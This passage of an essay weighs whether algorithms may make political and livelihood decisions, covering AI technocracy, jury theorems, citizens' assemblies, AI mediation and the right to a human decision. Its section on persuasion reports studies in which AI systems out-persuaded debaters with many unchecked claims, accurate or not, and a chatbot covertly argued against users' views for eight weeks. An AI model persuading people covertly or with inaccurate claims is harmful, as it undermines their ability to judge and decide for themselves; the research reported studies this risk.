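Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a more cautious case for algorithms in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He supposes that AI becomes better than people at forming policy, and considers the objections that people need to take part in politics, that government is not legitimate without their participation, that machines lack morality, and that AI would lack transparency and accountability. He concludes that none of these rules out an AI technocracy, as long as people control society's direction and basic goals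 and can step in if the system fails.

Those conditions are a large concession, and it's unclear how far people can control the goals while leaving the policies to AI. Everyone in the fishing town might want steady work and a reason for their children to stay, but still disagree about whether a 30 per cent risk of losing the fleet is acceptable. An AI that set the policy would have to decide that for them.

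Some people already campaign to give AI a role in political decisions. *Synthetic political actors*, a study of AI-driven candidates and parties, describes how their claims of efficiency and neutrality are combined with criticism of representative democracy. The efficiency claim may prove true, but neutrality is much harder to promise because any recommendation involves value choices.

### A town that says no

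People who reject an algorithm usually have doubts about its accuracy or how it works. A hypothetical case can remove those doubts. A government offers a fishing town an algorithm for choosing its main industry. The algorithm has already been tested in 200 towns. Twenty years later, residents called the choice a success in 85 of the 100 towns that followed the algorithm, and in 60 of the 100 that chose for themselves. The designers have published every step, and anyone who attends a few evening classes can work through the calculation by hand.

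The algorithm recommends that the residents give up fishing and work in turbine maintenance instead. The residents study the recommendation and agree that it is probably right about what would make them better off. Then they vote, by 70 per cent to 30, to make the decision themselves, and they keep the fleet. May the government impose the algorithm's recommendation?

A pure instrumentalist would say yes, unless forcing the town lowers the chance of success too far. The 85 towns had accepted the algorithm, and an unwilling one might fare worse. On this view, the government should still go ahead if compulsion lowered the chance from 85 to 70 per cent, but not if it lowered it to 50 per cent. The vote matters only as evidence of how much trouble compulsion would cause.

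Under Raz's theory, the answer depends on the independence condition. The algorithm seems to meet the normal justification thesis for most residents, and the vote doesn't change that, because on Kirby's reading consent matters only in marginal cases. The government has authority here if choosing a shared future is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than like choosing a spouse.

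Kirby also finds that Raz's writings support both answers to whether an authority's subjects must believe that it meets the conditions. If they must, the government would, strangely, have no authority over residents who think the town should decide for itself, but might have it over the 30 per cent who would have been happy to follow the algorithm.

Estlund would side with the town because the residents' objection is neither crazy nor vicious. They accept that the algorithm is accurate but, like Estlund, deny that accuracy makes anyone the boss. The outvoted minority has a complaint too, but an equal vote didn't require them to accept that the majority was wiser.

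For Danaher, the published explanation removes the opacity, but forcing residents to follow the algorithm would still shut them out of the decision, and he thinks legitimacy requires participation as well as understanding. He also gives weight to results, so a large enough gain might persuade him to accept the loss of participation. On Volkov's account, the town could no longer object to opacity and would have to show that the government was violating some other duty or right. Ferreira's argument gives residents a good reason to feel comfortable following the algorithm, but it doesn't establish that the government has a right to make them follow it.

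Sætra's conditions seem to depend on why the residents voted as they did. If they value life at sea more than the extra income, they have set a basic goal, and the algorithm should work within it. If they want exactly what the algorithm was designed to achieve but prefer their own plan, his defence favours the algorithm. The residents could reply that running their own town is one of their goals.

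The vote does show that residents don't accept the algorithm's rule. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which means that people accept a power, from prescriptive legitimacy, which means that they ought to accept it. A town could be wrong to reject an authority, as a driver might be wrong to reject the speed limit.

In this case, though, Estlund's answer seems best, largely because the residents themselves stand to lose by their choice. They are giving up a 25-point better chance of success, and an adult patient may give up more than that by refusing treatment. The comparison is imperfect because the outvoted minority and the town's children will share the loss without having chosen it.

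The answer would change if the fleet were destroying a fish stock that other towns depended on. The government could then limit the catch, however the residents had voted. But its right to do so would come from its duty to protect the other towns, and it could set the limit without choosing what the residents should do instead.

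## What democratic deliberation adds

The fishing town that turned down the algorithm's advice decided by debating and voting. People defend that way of deciding on two grounds. One is that public debate and voting find better answers than other methods do. The other is that people who will live with a decision have a claim to share in making it, whatever the answer. Accurate algorithms threaten the first defence much more than the second, because a resident who values debate only for its answers has little reason to hold one if a model's answers are better.

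### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the first defence its mathematical form in 1785. He considered questions with one right answer and one wrong one, such as whether the fleet would survive without its subsidy. His jury theorem makes two assumptions about the voters:

- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability, which is above one half.
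- Independence: knowing whether one voter is right tells us nothing about whether another is.

If both hold, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

Suppose 101 residents vote and each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average about 61 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. The majority is therefore right about 98 per cent of the time. If each resident is right only 52 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 66 per cent of the time. At 48 per cent each, the figure falls to 34 per cent, and adding voters lowers it further.

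An algorithm that was right 90 per cent of the time would therefore be less accurate than the first group and more accurate than the second. The second group could match it by growing to about 1,000 voters, provided they stayed independent.

A secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to one another still share evidence, and misleading evidence makes them err together. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List say this is arguably true of every courtroom and of many expert panels. If all the residents rely on one survey of fish stocks that misleads them one time in ten, even a million voters would be wrong about one time in ten.

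The theorem also requires a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. It can apply to a forecast about the fleet, but not obviously to a judgment about how bad losing the fleet would be.

### When voters consult the same AI

If all 101 residents of a town follow one model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 90 per cent of the time, because 101 copies of an answer carry no more information than one. This is a large improvement if each resident, judging independently, would have been right 52 per cent of the time. If each would have been right 60 per cent of the time, following the model lowers the majority's accuracy from 98 to 90 per cent, even though each resident has good reason to follow it because it makes their own vote much more reliable.

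Copying can have this effect even when not everyone does it. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) discusses a standard model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise uses her own judgement. Suppose each resident has a one in three chance of copying the AI, and is right 60 per cent of the time when she doesn't. When the AI is wrong, she votes correctly only if she ignores it and is right on her own, a probability of 2/3 × 0.6, or 40 per cent. The majority will then almost always be wrong, so the town is again right only about 90 per cent of the time.

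With these numbers, as long as residents copy the AI less than one time in six, each is still more likely than not to vote correctly when the AI is wrong, and the majority of a large enough electorate will vote correctly.

The town could also let the AI contribute without letting it dominate. By a standard result in voting theory, each independent source should be weighted by the logarithm of its odds of being right. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a resident who is right 60 per cent of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the model should count for about five residents. Giving it five votes would raise the town's accuracy from 98 to about 99 per cent. If residents were right only 52 per cent of the time, the model should count for about 27 of them. This is not a practical way to run an election, but the calculation shows how much weight a good model deserves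 when its mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's.

Residents could consult several models instead, but their agreement may be misleading. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that a majority of 20 independent advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, would almost never be wrong. A user would still see at least two advisers on each side about 61 per cent of the time. Three such advisers would all be wrong together once in 1,000 questions if they were independent, but once in ten if they always made the same mistakes. Either way, the user would see three matching answers when all three were wrong.

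### Landemore's argument from diversity

The jury theorem supports voting more than debate, since people who talk to one another influence one another. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends both. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and on their cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how they represent problems, look for solutions and understand what causes what.

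Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which eleven of twelve jurors first vote to convict. The twelfth doubts the case but can't refute it alone. A juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and another notices the marks glasses have left on a witness's nose. By the end, all twelve vote to acquit.

Landemore's mathematical support comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled problem-solvers taking turns. The first improves a solution until she gets stuck, then the next takes over, and the group stops only when no member can improve it further. The best individual solvers may all think alike and get stuck in the same place, so a varied group of weaker ones can get further.

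Diversity also helps when people simply combine their estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as the care assessors' did. For a given average squared error, the combined estimate is more accurate when the individual estimates differ more.

Critics think Landemore draws more from these results than they support. *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) points out that her argument rests heavily on Hong and Page, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) attacks both the theorem and her use of it. Two of the theorem's assumptions seem especially hard to meet in politics. One is that somebody in the pool can improve any solution that falls short of the best. The other is that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better, which isn't true of residents who disagree about whether the fleet matters more than income.

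The argument also supports diversity more directly than it supports democracy. A minister could appoint a council of nine people who think very differently and give nobody else a vote. Landemore answers that including more people is a dependable way to get diversity, but she accepts that a majority will amplify any prejudice its members share. If residents all prepare for the debate with the same chatbot, they may bring less diversity than expected for a group their size.

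### Equality as a reason to share decisions

Thomas Christiano's defence of democracy doesn't depend on its finding better answers. His argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) runs roughly like this:

- A society should advance its members' interests equally, and they should be able to see that it does.
- People disagree about what this requires, and each tends to be biased towards the interests and ways of life she knows best.
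- If some people's judgement counts for more, the others have good reason to think that the society treats their interests as less important.
- Therefore each person should have an equal say in collective decisions.

A deckhand who loses a fair vote can still see that his judgement counted as much as the harbour master's. If a ministry instead imposes an algorithm's choice, even a good one, he has no such assurance, because somebody in the ministry decided what the algorithm should aim for.

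Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None II* (2014), starts instead from people's objection to being another person's inferior. Having to obey someone with more power over common decisions is one way of being inferior. Equal voting prevents this because everyone has the same opportunity to influence the result. On Kolodny's account, it doesn't matter that a single vote in a large town has almost no chance of changing the outcome, as long as nobody else's vote has a greater chance.

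If a coin toss settled where to build the harbour, nobody would be anyone's inferior, and the same might be true of an algorithm that no person controlled. Kolodny's complaint applies instead to the people who choose the algorithm and can change it. If residents have equal power to adopt, amend and drop it, most of the complaint disappears. Christiano would probably also require that residents be able to see that the algorithm gives their interests equal weight.

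These defences give people a claim to an equal say, but not necessarily a duty to meet and debate. A town could vote with little discussion and still meet both men's main requirement. Cristina Lafont offers a stronger reason for debate.

### Lafont's case against shortcuts

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), Lafont says that people govern themselves when they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. They need reasons for each law that they can examine, and a way to contest the law if those reasons are poor, but they needn't have chosen it or think it the best one.

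She accepts that citizens have to defer to others much of the time, but she opposes blind deference, where people must accept a decision with no way to check it or push back. She finds it in three proposed shortcuts: treating the majority's verdict as the end of the argument, giving decisions to experts, and giving them to a randomly selected group of citizens. In each case, some people decide and the rest have to hope they decided well.

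Her reasoning also applies to algorithms. A ministry that says "the model has found the best industry for your town" asks residents to defer to the model as they would to experts. But residents can't question a model at a public hearing, as they could an expert, and they may wrongly assume that it has no values built in. Better predictions wouldn't answer this objection, but publishing the model's goals, giving reasons for its recommendation and letting residents reopen the decision would answer much of it.

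The political theorist Robert Goodin replied to Lafont in 2020 that deference comes in degrees. Few people want a public debate about the software that schedules road repairs, and a town that held one would have less time to debate its harbour. Lafont's objection seems strongest when a decision is important, hard to reverse, and dependent on values that residents dispute.

### How public debate goes wrong

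Real debates often fall short of all these theories. Turnout was below 15 per cent in the latest mayoral elections in 10 of the 30 largest US cities, according to Portland State University's *Who Votes for Mayor?* (2016). Low turnout alone needn't make a decision less accurate, since 101 independent voters can decide well for 10,000 people, but it does harm when non-voters have different interests from voters.

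Public meetings can be even less representative. Einstein, Palmer and Glick used the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns to find out who spoke (*Who Participates in Local Government?*, 2019). Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners, and only about 15 per cent supported the new housing under discussion. In 2010, 58 per cent of the state's voters had chosen to keep its affordable-housing law, so a council that relied on its meetings to gauge residents' views would have misjudged them badly.

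Some people who take part in a deliberation are also heard less than others. In an experiment published in 2012, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker asked groups of five to discuss redistributing income. Women who were outnumbered by men spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority. The gap disappeared when the group had to be unanimous, perhaps because the men then needed the women's agreement.

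Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005, researchers had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups, with each city's residents meeting separately. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that most of the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Differences of opinion within the groups shrank.

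A minority may fare worst under a majority that feels no need to give reasons. Some Swiss municipalities let residents vote on individual immigrants' citizenship applications until court rulings forced them to hand the decisions to elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019) found in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* that naturalisation rates then rose by about 60 per cent. Councillors had to justify rejections, and courts could review them. The votes also affected livelihoods. A related study of applicants who narrowly won or lost found that citizenship raised earnings by about $5,000 a year over the next 15 years.

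The Swiss case counts against letting a majority decide about individuals, but it supports giving reasons for decisions. It also fits Christiano's theory, in which a majority loses its authority when it publicly treats some people as inferiors. An algorithm with fixed criteria might have protected the applicants as well as the councils did, as long as its designers hadn't trained it on the residents' past votes.

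### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies such as Ireland's are designed to address several of these problems. Organisers choose members at random, balance the group by age, sex, region and similar traits, and provide facilitators who try to make sure everyone speaks.

Related experiments suggest that this structure counters polarisation. In 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 US voters together for a long weekend of moderated discussion in mixed groups. Compared with a control group, participants moved closer together on the most divisive policies and became less hostile to the other party. Mixed membership may not be essential. In a Finnish experiment on immigration (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015), like-minded groups with facilitators and rules of discussion did not become more extreme. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, summarise a similar pattern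 across many deliberative polls, which measure opinions before and after structured discussion. People who knew least at the start changed their minds most, and party cues lost some of their influence.

Random selection doesn't remove self-selection. Climate Assembly UK sent invitations to 30,000 addresses, and about 1,750 people, or 6 per cent, volunteered. The organisers chose about 110 of them to match the population, including its level of concern about climate change, but couldn't match it for willingness to give up several weekends.

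Ireland's citizens' assemblies provide both the best-known success and a warning. In April 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair voted to allow abortion much more widely, and 64 per cent favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. But in March 2024 voters rejected two amendments on the family and care that grew out of a later assembly's work, with 68 and 74 per cent voting against them. The defeats show that a country can't assume its assembly speaks for everyone, although voters may not have disagreed with the assembly's members, because the government had changed their wording.

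Lafont expects such gaps because members hear evidence and change their minds, and the more they learn, the less they resemble the people who stayed at home. She would use assemblies to start and inform a wider debate, but objects to giving them the final decision. The Irish practice of following an assembly with a referendum is largely consistent with her view, but it is slow. The first assembly began work 19 months before the abortion vote, and a fishing town losing one boat a month would lose 19 in that time. Continuing the subsidy while residents deliberate would protect the fleet at a known cost.

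The evidence on assemblies mainly concerns what members learn, how their opinions change and how they treat one another. It supports the claim that debate can be fair and informed. There is much less evidence on whether an assembly would choose an industry better than a council or an algorithm would, because hardly anyone has compared assemblies' decisions with later results.

### AI as a mediator

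In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do some of a facilitator's work. Tessler and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
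2. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the statement that came out on top.
4. Members criticised this statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The final statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's opinion. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample produced similar results.

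The mediators were other participants who were offered a bonus for writing well, not professionals, so a 56 per cent preference is a modest win. The language models were also much weaker than today's. A current system would probably write better statements, but that wouldn't answer the objections to the method.

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra, who defended an AI technocracy in 2020, argues that exchanging text with a machine isn't deliberation. Participants never met, and the researchers measured agreement rather than trust or respect among them. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less closely. A group might then agree on a skilfully worded sentence that each member reads differently. If the fishing town endorsed "a harbour that honours our past and secures our future", it would still have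 to choose between boats and turbines.

### Losers' consent and larger debates

More recent research has studied whether people on the losing side accept the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues ran an experiment with 181 Americans on three proposals about work, including a $30-an-hour minimum wage (*AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026). Some participants first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some could explore a display that arranged people by their predicted support for a proposal and played clips of them describing their experiences. Others did both or neither.

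Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. Those who had seen the display trusted the outcome 0.71 standard deviations more and better understood how the group had reached it. Their support for the policies hardly changed. The interview had little effect on trust, but it made people feel more heard.

Fulay and colleagues fixed the results in advance and chose which profiles to show participants to match those results. This was a reasonable way to put every participant on the losing side, but participants came to trust a decision that no group had made. A government could use the same display to win consent for a decision it had already made. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy unless people can check how the decision was made.

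Cost is still a strong reason to use such tools. Fulay and colleagues report that an in-person assembly often has room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while their AI conducted more than 90 interviews in two days.

In a large debate, unlike a small meeting, people can't consider every idea. If 10,000 residents submit 2,000 ideas and each rates 50 of them, the organisers will have only 2.5 per cent of the possible ratings. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the choices involved in using an algorithm to decide which ideas to show to whom and how to summarise the replies. Fair representation is among the hardest. Suppose 60 per cent of residents approve of the same five ideas and 40 per cent approve of five others. A page showing the five most popular ideas would leave out all those the 40 per cent support.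 Grossi notes that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to which algorithms these platforms should use.

Whoever selects the arguments has much of the power over the outcome, even if the vote count is honest. Syed and colleagues therefore want a published rule that any voter can recompute and adjust. Their rule ranks arguments by how many people endorse them and by the links people draw between supporting and opposing arguments, without interpreting the text. In about 17,000 simulated runs, the arguments it selected covered only about 3.5 percentage points fewer of the available reasons than the best possible selection, so by this measure voters lose little by refusing an opaque system.

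The rule had weaknesses too. When all contributors gave proper reasons, it covered no more reasons than random selection did. When a coordinated group flooded the debate with similar arguments, coverage fell from 81 to 34 per cent, or to 44 per cent with a correction for the number of authors. The voters were also simulated, and real people may lose interest long before they adjust a ranking rule.

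### Persuasion by AI

An AI system that mediates a debate could also steer it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can do this in experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. Coaching them with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test, AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

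The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

This last finding is the most troubling for deliberation. Debate is meant to change people's minds with reasons, so persuasion itself is no threat. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes can't inspect many of them, so the distinction becomes hard to maintain even when nobody intends to deceive.

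Outside the laboratory, the effects look much smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found no measurable effect from ordinary informational chats, but did find a clear effect when the researchers told the model to argue a side.

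Campaigns have run into the same limit. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one US firm sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections and got about 35,000 conversations with its AI agents. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which about one in 25 Americans changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot. At that rate, the firm's conversations would have changed about 1,400 voting intentions. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues more generally that the persuasive power seen in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. Still, a 1-point shift could decide a close referendum, and one chatbot company can reach far more people than a campaign can.

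A citizens' assembly is more like a persuasion experiment than an election, because its members have agreed to read, listen and reply for hours. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who began as opponents of a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. Some might have changed their minds anyway, but in an assembly of 99 members, even the lowest of these rates would turn a proposal's 54 to 45 defeat into a 58 to 41 victory. One-sided advocacy is therefore dangerous in an assembly whether it comes from a person or an AI, and more dangerous when it comes from an AI.

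Organisers can give opposing sides equal time with equally capable models, limit the AI's messages to human length, have someone check its claims before members rely on them, and publish the instructions and transcripts. They could also delay the vote. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Few assemblies can wait that long, and a shorter delay would help less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

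## The claim to have one's livelihood decided by a person

A citizens' assembly makes recommendations that affect many people at once, but a courier who learns that a delivery company is about to close her account faces a decision about her alone. She will probably want a person to look at her case. So will a claimant about to lose a benefit or an employee picked for redundancy.

If people judged cases about livelihoods more accurately than algorithms, accuracy would be reason enough to have a person decide them. The claim to a human decision is harder to defend when the algorithm makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a delivery platform investigates 1,000 courier accounts a year for fraud, and half of them belong to honest couriers. Its managers would wrongly close 60 honest couriers' accounts, while an algorithm that catches just as many fraudsters would wrongly close 30. Anyone who thinks the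 platform owes its couriers a human decision has to explain why 30 more honest people a year should lose their income for it. Having a manager check the algorithm's output may not prevent these extra closures, since reviewers often add errors of their own.

People already play a part in every automated decision, because they choose the data, the goal and the threshold. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) therefore thinks the claim is about timing, since the courier wants a person to consider her case after the algorithm has produced its output. She might be owed this because she should be heard, because she should get reasons, because someone should answer for the decision, or because she should be judged by someone who could be in her place.

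### Being heard

The courier may know something that isn't in the platform's records. Perhaps the algorithm flagged her because her account was in use on two phones, and she can explain that her phone broke mid-shift. Huq retells a real case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

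Cases like Taylor's are a strong reason to let people add facts, but a weaker reason to require that a human receive them. A platform could have an AI voice agent ask about the phones before closing the account. Unlike a fixed scoring formula, a general AI model can also respond to an explanation that its designers didn't anticipate.

Some lawyers think being heard matters even when it can't change the result, because people need to explain themselves to whoever is judging them. Huq doubts that this supports a right to a human decision. A legislature can change thousands of people's entitlements without hearing from each of them, and most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer. A hearing can also be humiliating, since a powerful stranger goes through a claimant's failings and may simply dislike her. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, have said it is easier to talk to because they don't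 feel judged.

These points show that some people would be better off without a human hearing, but they don't help a courier who wants one. A platform could respect both preferences by letting each courier choose. The number of extra errors would then depend on how many couriers chose a manager, and the errors would mostly affect people who had accepted the risk.

### Being given reasons

A courier who knows why the platform closed her account can challenge the decision or avoid the same problem on another platform. If the company ends her income without explanation, she may feel that it is treating her with contempt.

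Putting a manager in charge doesn't guarantee that the worker will get reasons for the decision. Huq observes that a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. A manager who only approves an algorithm's output has no reasons of his own to give. If the platform told the worker that two phones had used her account on 3 March, and that this alone had put her over the limit, that would be more useful to her than a manager's assurance that he had considered her case carefully.

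Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. For example, a platform might start by asking whether a courier is reliable and end up asking how many minutes late she was. Even a clear explanation of the lateness figure wouldn't settle whether she is reliable.

Language models can now read a courier's written explanation for being late, but someone must still decide whether her excuse was good enough. Huq himself thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and many dismissals have one. Whether two people are sharing an account is mostly a matter of evidence, but deciding whether a courier deserves a penalty for stopping to help an injured cyclist requires ethical judgment. The need for reasons therefore supports a human decision in cases that require such judgment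 and published criteria in the rest.

### Having someone answerable

One reason to make a named manager responsible for each closure is that nobody can sue an algorithm or make it feel ashamed. But the manager may then be blamed for failures they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person in this position to the crumple zone of a car. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system.

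One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

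Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error, and much of the news coverage concentrated on the operators. They had made mistakes, as Elish accepts. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the problem that led to the clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and the control room's designers had given the operators misleading information.

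Elish applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver had been watching a video on her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had chosen a safety system that depended on one person staying alert for hours with little to do.

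A reviewer of account closures could end up in a similar position. Suppose the platform has a manager approve 400 closures in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. If a journalist finds a serious mistake, the company can say that a human made the decision, and discipline him. Without a reviewer, it would have to defend its algorithm. Nominal review can therefore make the company less accountable to couriers than open automation would.

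The problem disappears if the manager has time to read the file and is free to reject the algorithm's output, because he has real control over what he answers for. But executives can also answer for a fully automated system if the law makes the company compensate people for its mistakes. Accountability is a good reason to require a responsible person, but that person could be whoever chose the algorithm.

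### Being judged by someone who could stand in one's place

Defences of human judgement that rely on machines' mistakes will become less convincing as the machines improve. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for one that would still hold if machines made better decisions. Their argument runs roughly like this:

- In a democracy, the people who make decisions should also be exposed to decisions of the same kind, so that the judge and the judged could in principle swap places.
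- An AI judge can never be in the position of the person it judges.
- Therefore replacing human judges with AI violates democratic equality, even if the AI's decisions are better.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be a defendant, and knowing this should make her take the decision more seriously. They suggest that the legal system isn't ready for robot judges, because a robot can't be a defendant.

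Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For instance, if the purpose is to stop judges from imposing penalties they will never face, legislators who are subject to the same penalties could set limits for the AI. This is a good reply to someone who values role reversibility for its effects, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that being judged by an equal is part of what self-government means.

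The ideal of role reversibility fits many decisions about livelihoods badly, even when people make them. A platform's salaried manager is unlikely to depend on the courier algorithm for his income, and no courier will ever decide whether the manager keeps his job. A benefits officer comes closer to the ideal, because she might lose her job and have to claim benefits herself. For the courier, the ideal seems to favour a decision by a panel of fellow couriers over one by a manager.

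In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversibility makes mercy possible and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But someone without a right to mercy might still have a right to face a person who can show it. A prisoner can have a right to petition for a pardon, for example, even though nobody owes him one. In practice, though, decision-makers may save their mercy for people they find sympathetic. A courier who tells her story well could keep her account while a less articulate courier with the same excuse loses his.

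### Dignity and *Magnifica Humanitas*

People often sum up these claims by saying that an automated decision offends human dignity. The Catholic Church has made dignity central to its response to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical (a formal papal letter), addresses how to safeguard the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

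The date links AI to an older argument about work. The new encyclical's introduction begins with a section called "The res novae of our time". The Latin phrase means "new things" and echoes the title of Leo XIII's 1891 letter. In that letter, Leo condemned employers who used workers as things for making money, and held that a wage could be unjust even if the worker had agreed to it. By the same reasoning, even if a courier has accepted a platform's terms, it may still be wrong for the platform to end her livelihood without anyone considering her situation.

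Huq is wary of relying on dignity without a fuller theory of what it requires. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five different ways. Leo XIII's principle also seems to apply more directly to how an employer treats workers than to who makes the decision. Many of the factory owners he criticised used people as things without any algorithms. Under his principle, it would be wrong for a platform to close honest couriers' accounts because checking them cost too much, whether a manager or a program made the decision.

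### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq concludes that none of the usual grounds justifies a general right to a human decision. He tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision for tasks that suit machines. At a minimum, the algorithm shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's common performance standards. He leaves open exactly what else due process, privacy and equality would require.

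He wants the law to consider all the errors a system makes, including those that affect people who never complain. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives his example of a grading system in which most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low marks. If human reviewers wrongly raise those marks, the appeals add errors. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

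Appeals could have a similar effect on the delivery platform. Suppose the algorithm closes 500 accounts, of which 470 belong to fraudsters and 30 to honest couriers. Half of the honest couriers (15) and a tenth of the fraudsters (47) appeal. If the manager reinstates 12 of the honest couriers and 14 of the fraudsters, the appeals correct 12 errors but create 14. They would still be worthwhile if wrongly ending someone's livelihood were more than about 1.2 times as bad as leaving a fraudster on the platform, and most people would probably accept that it is.

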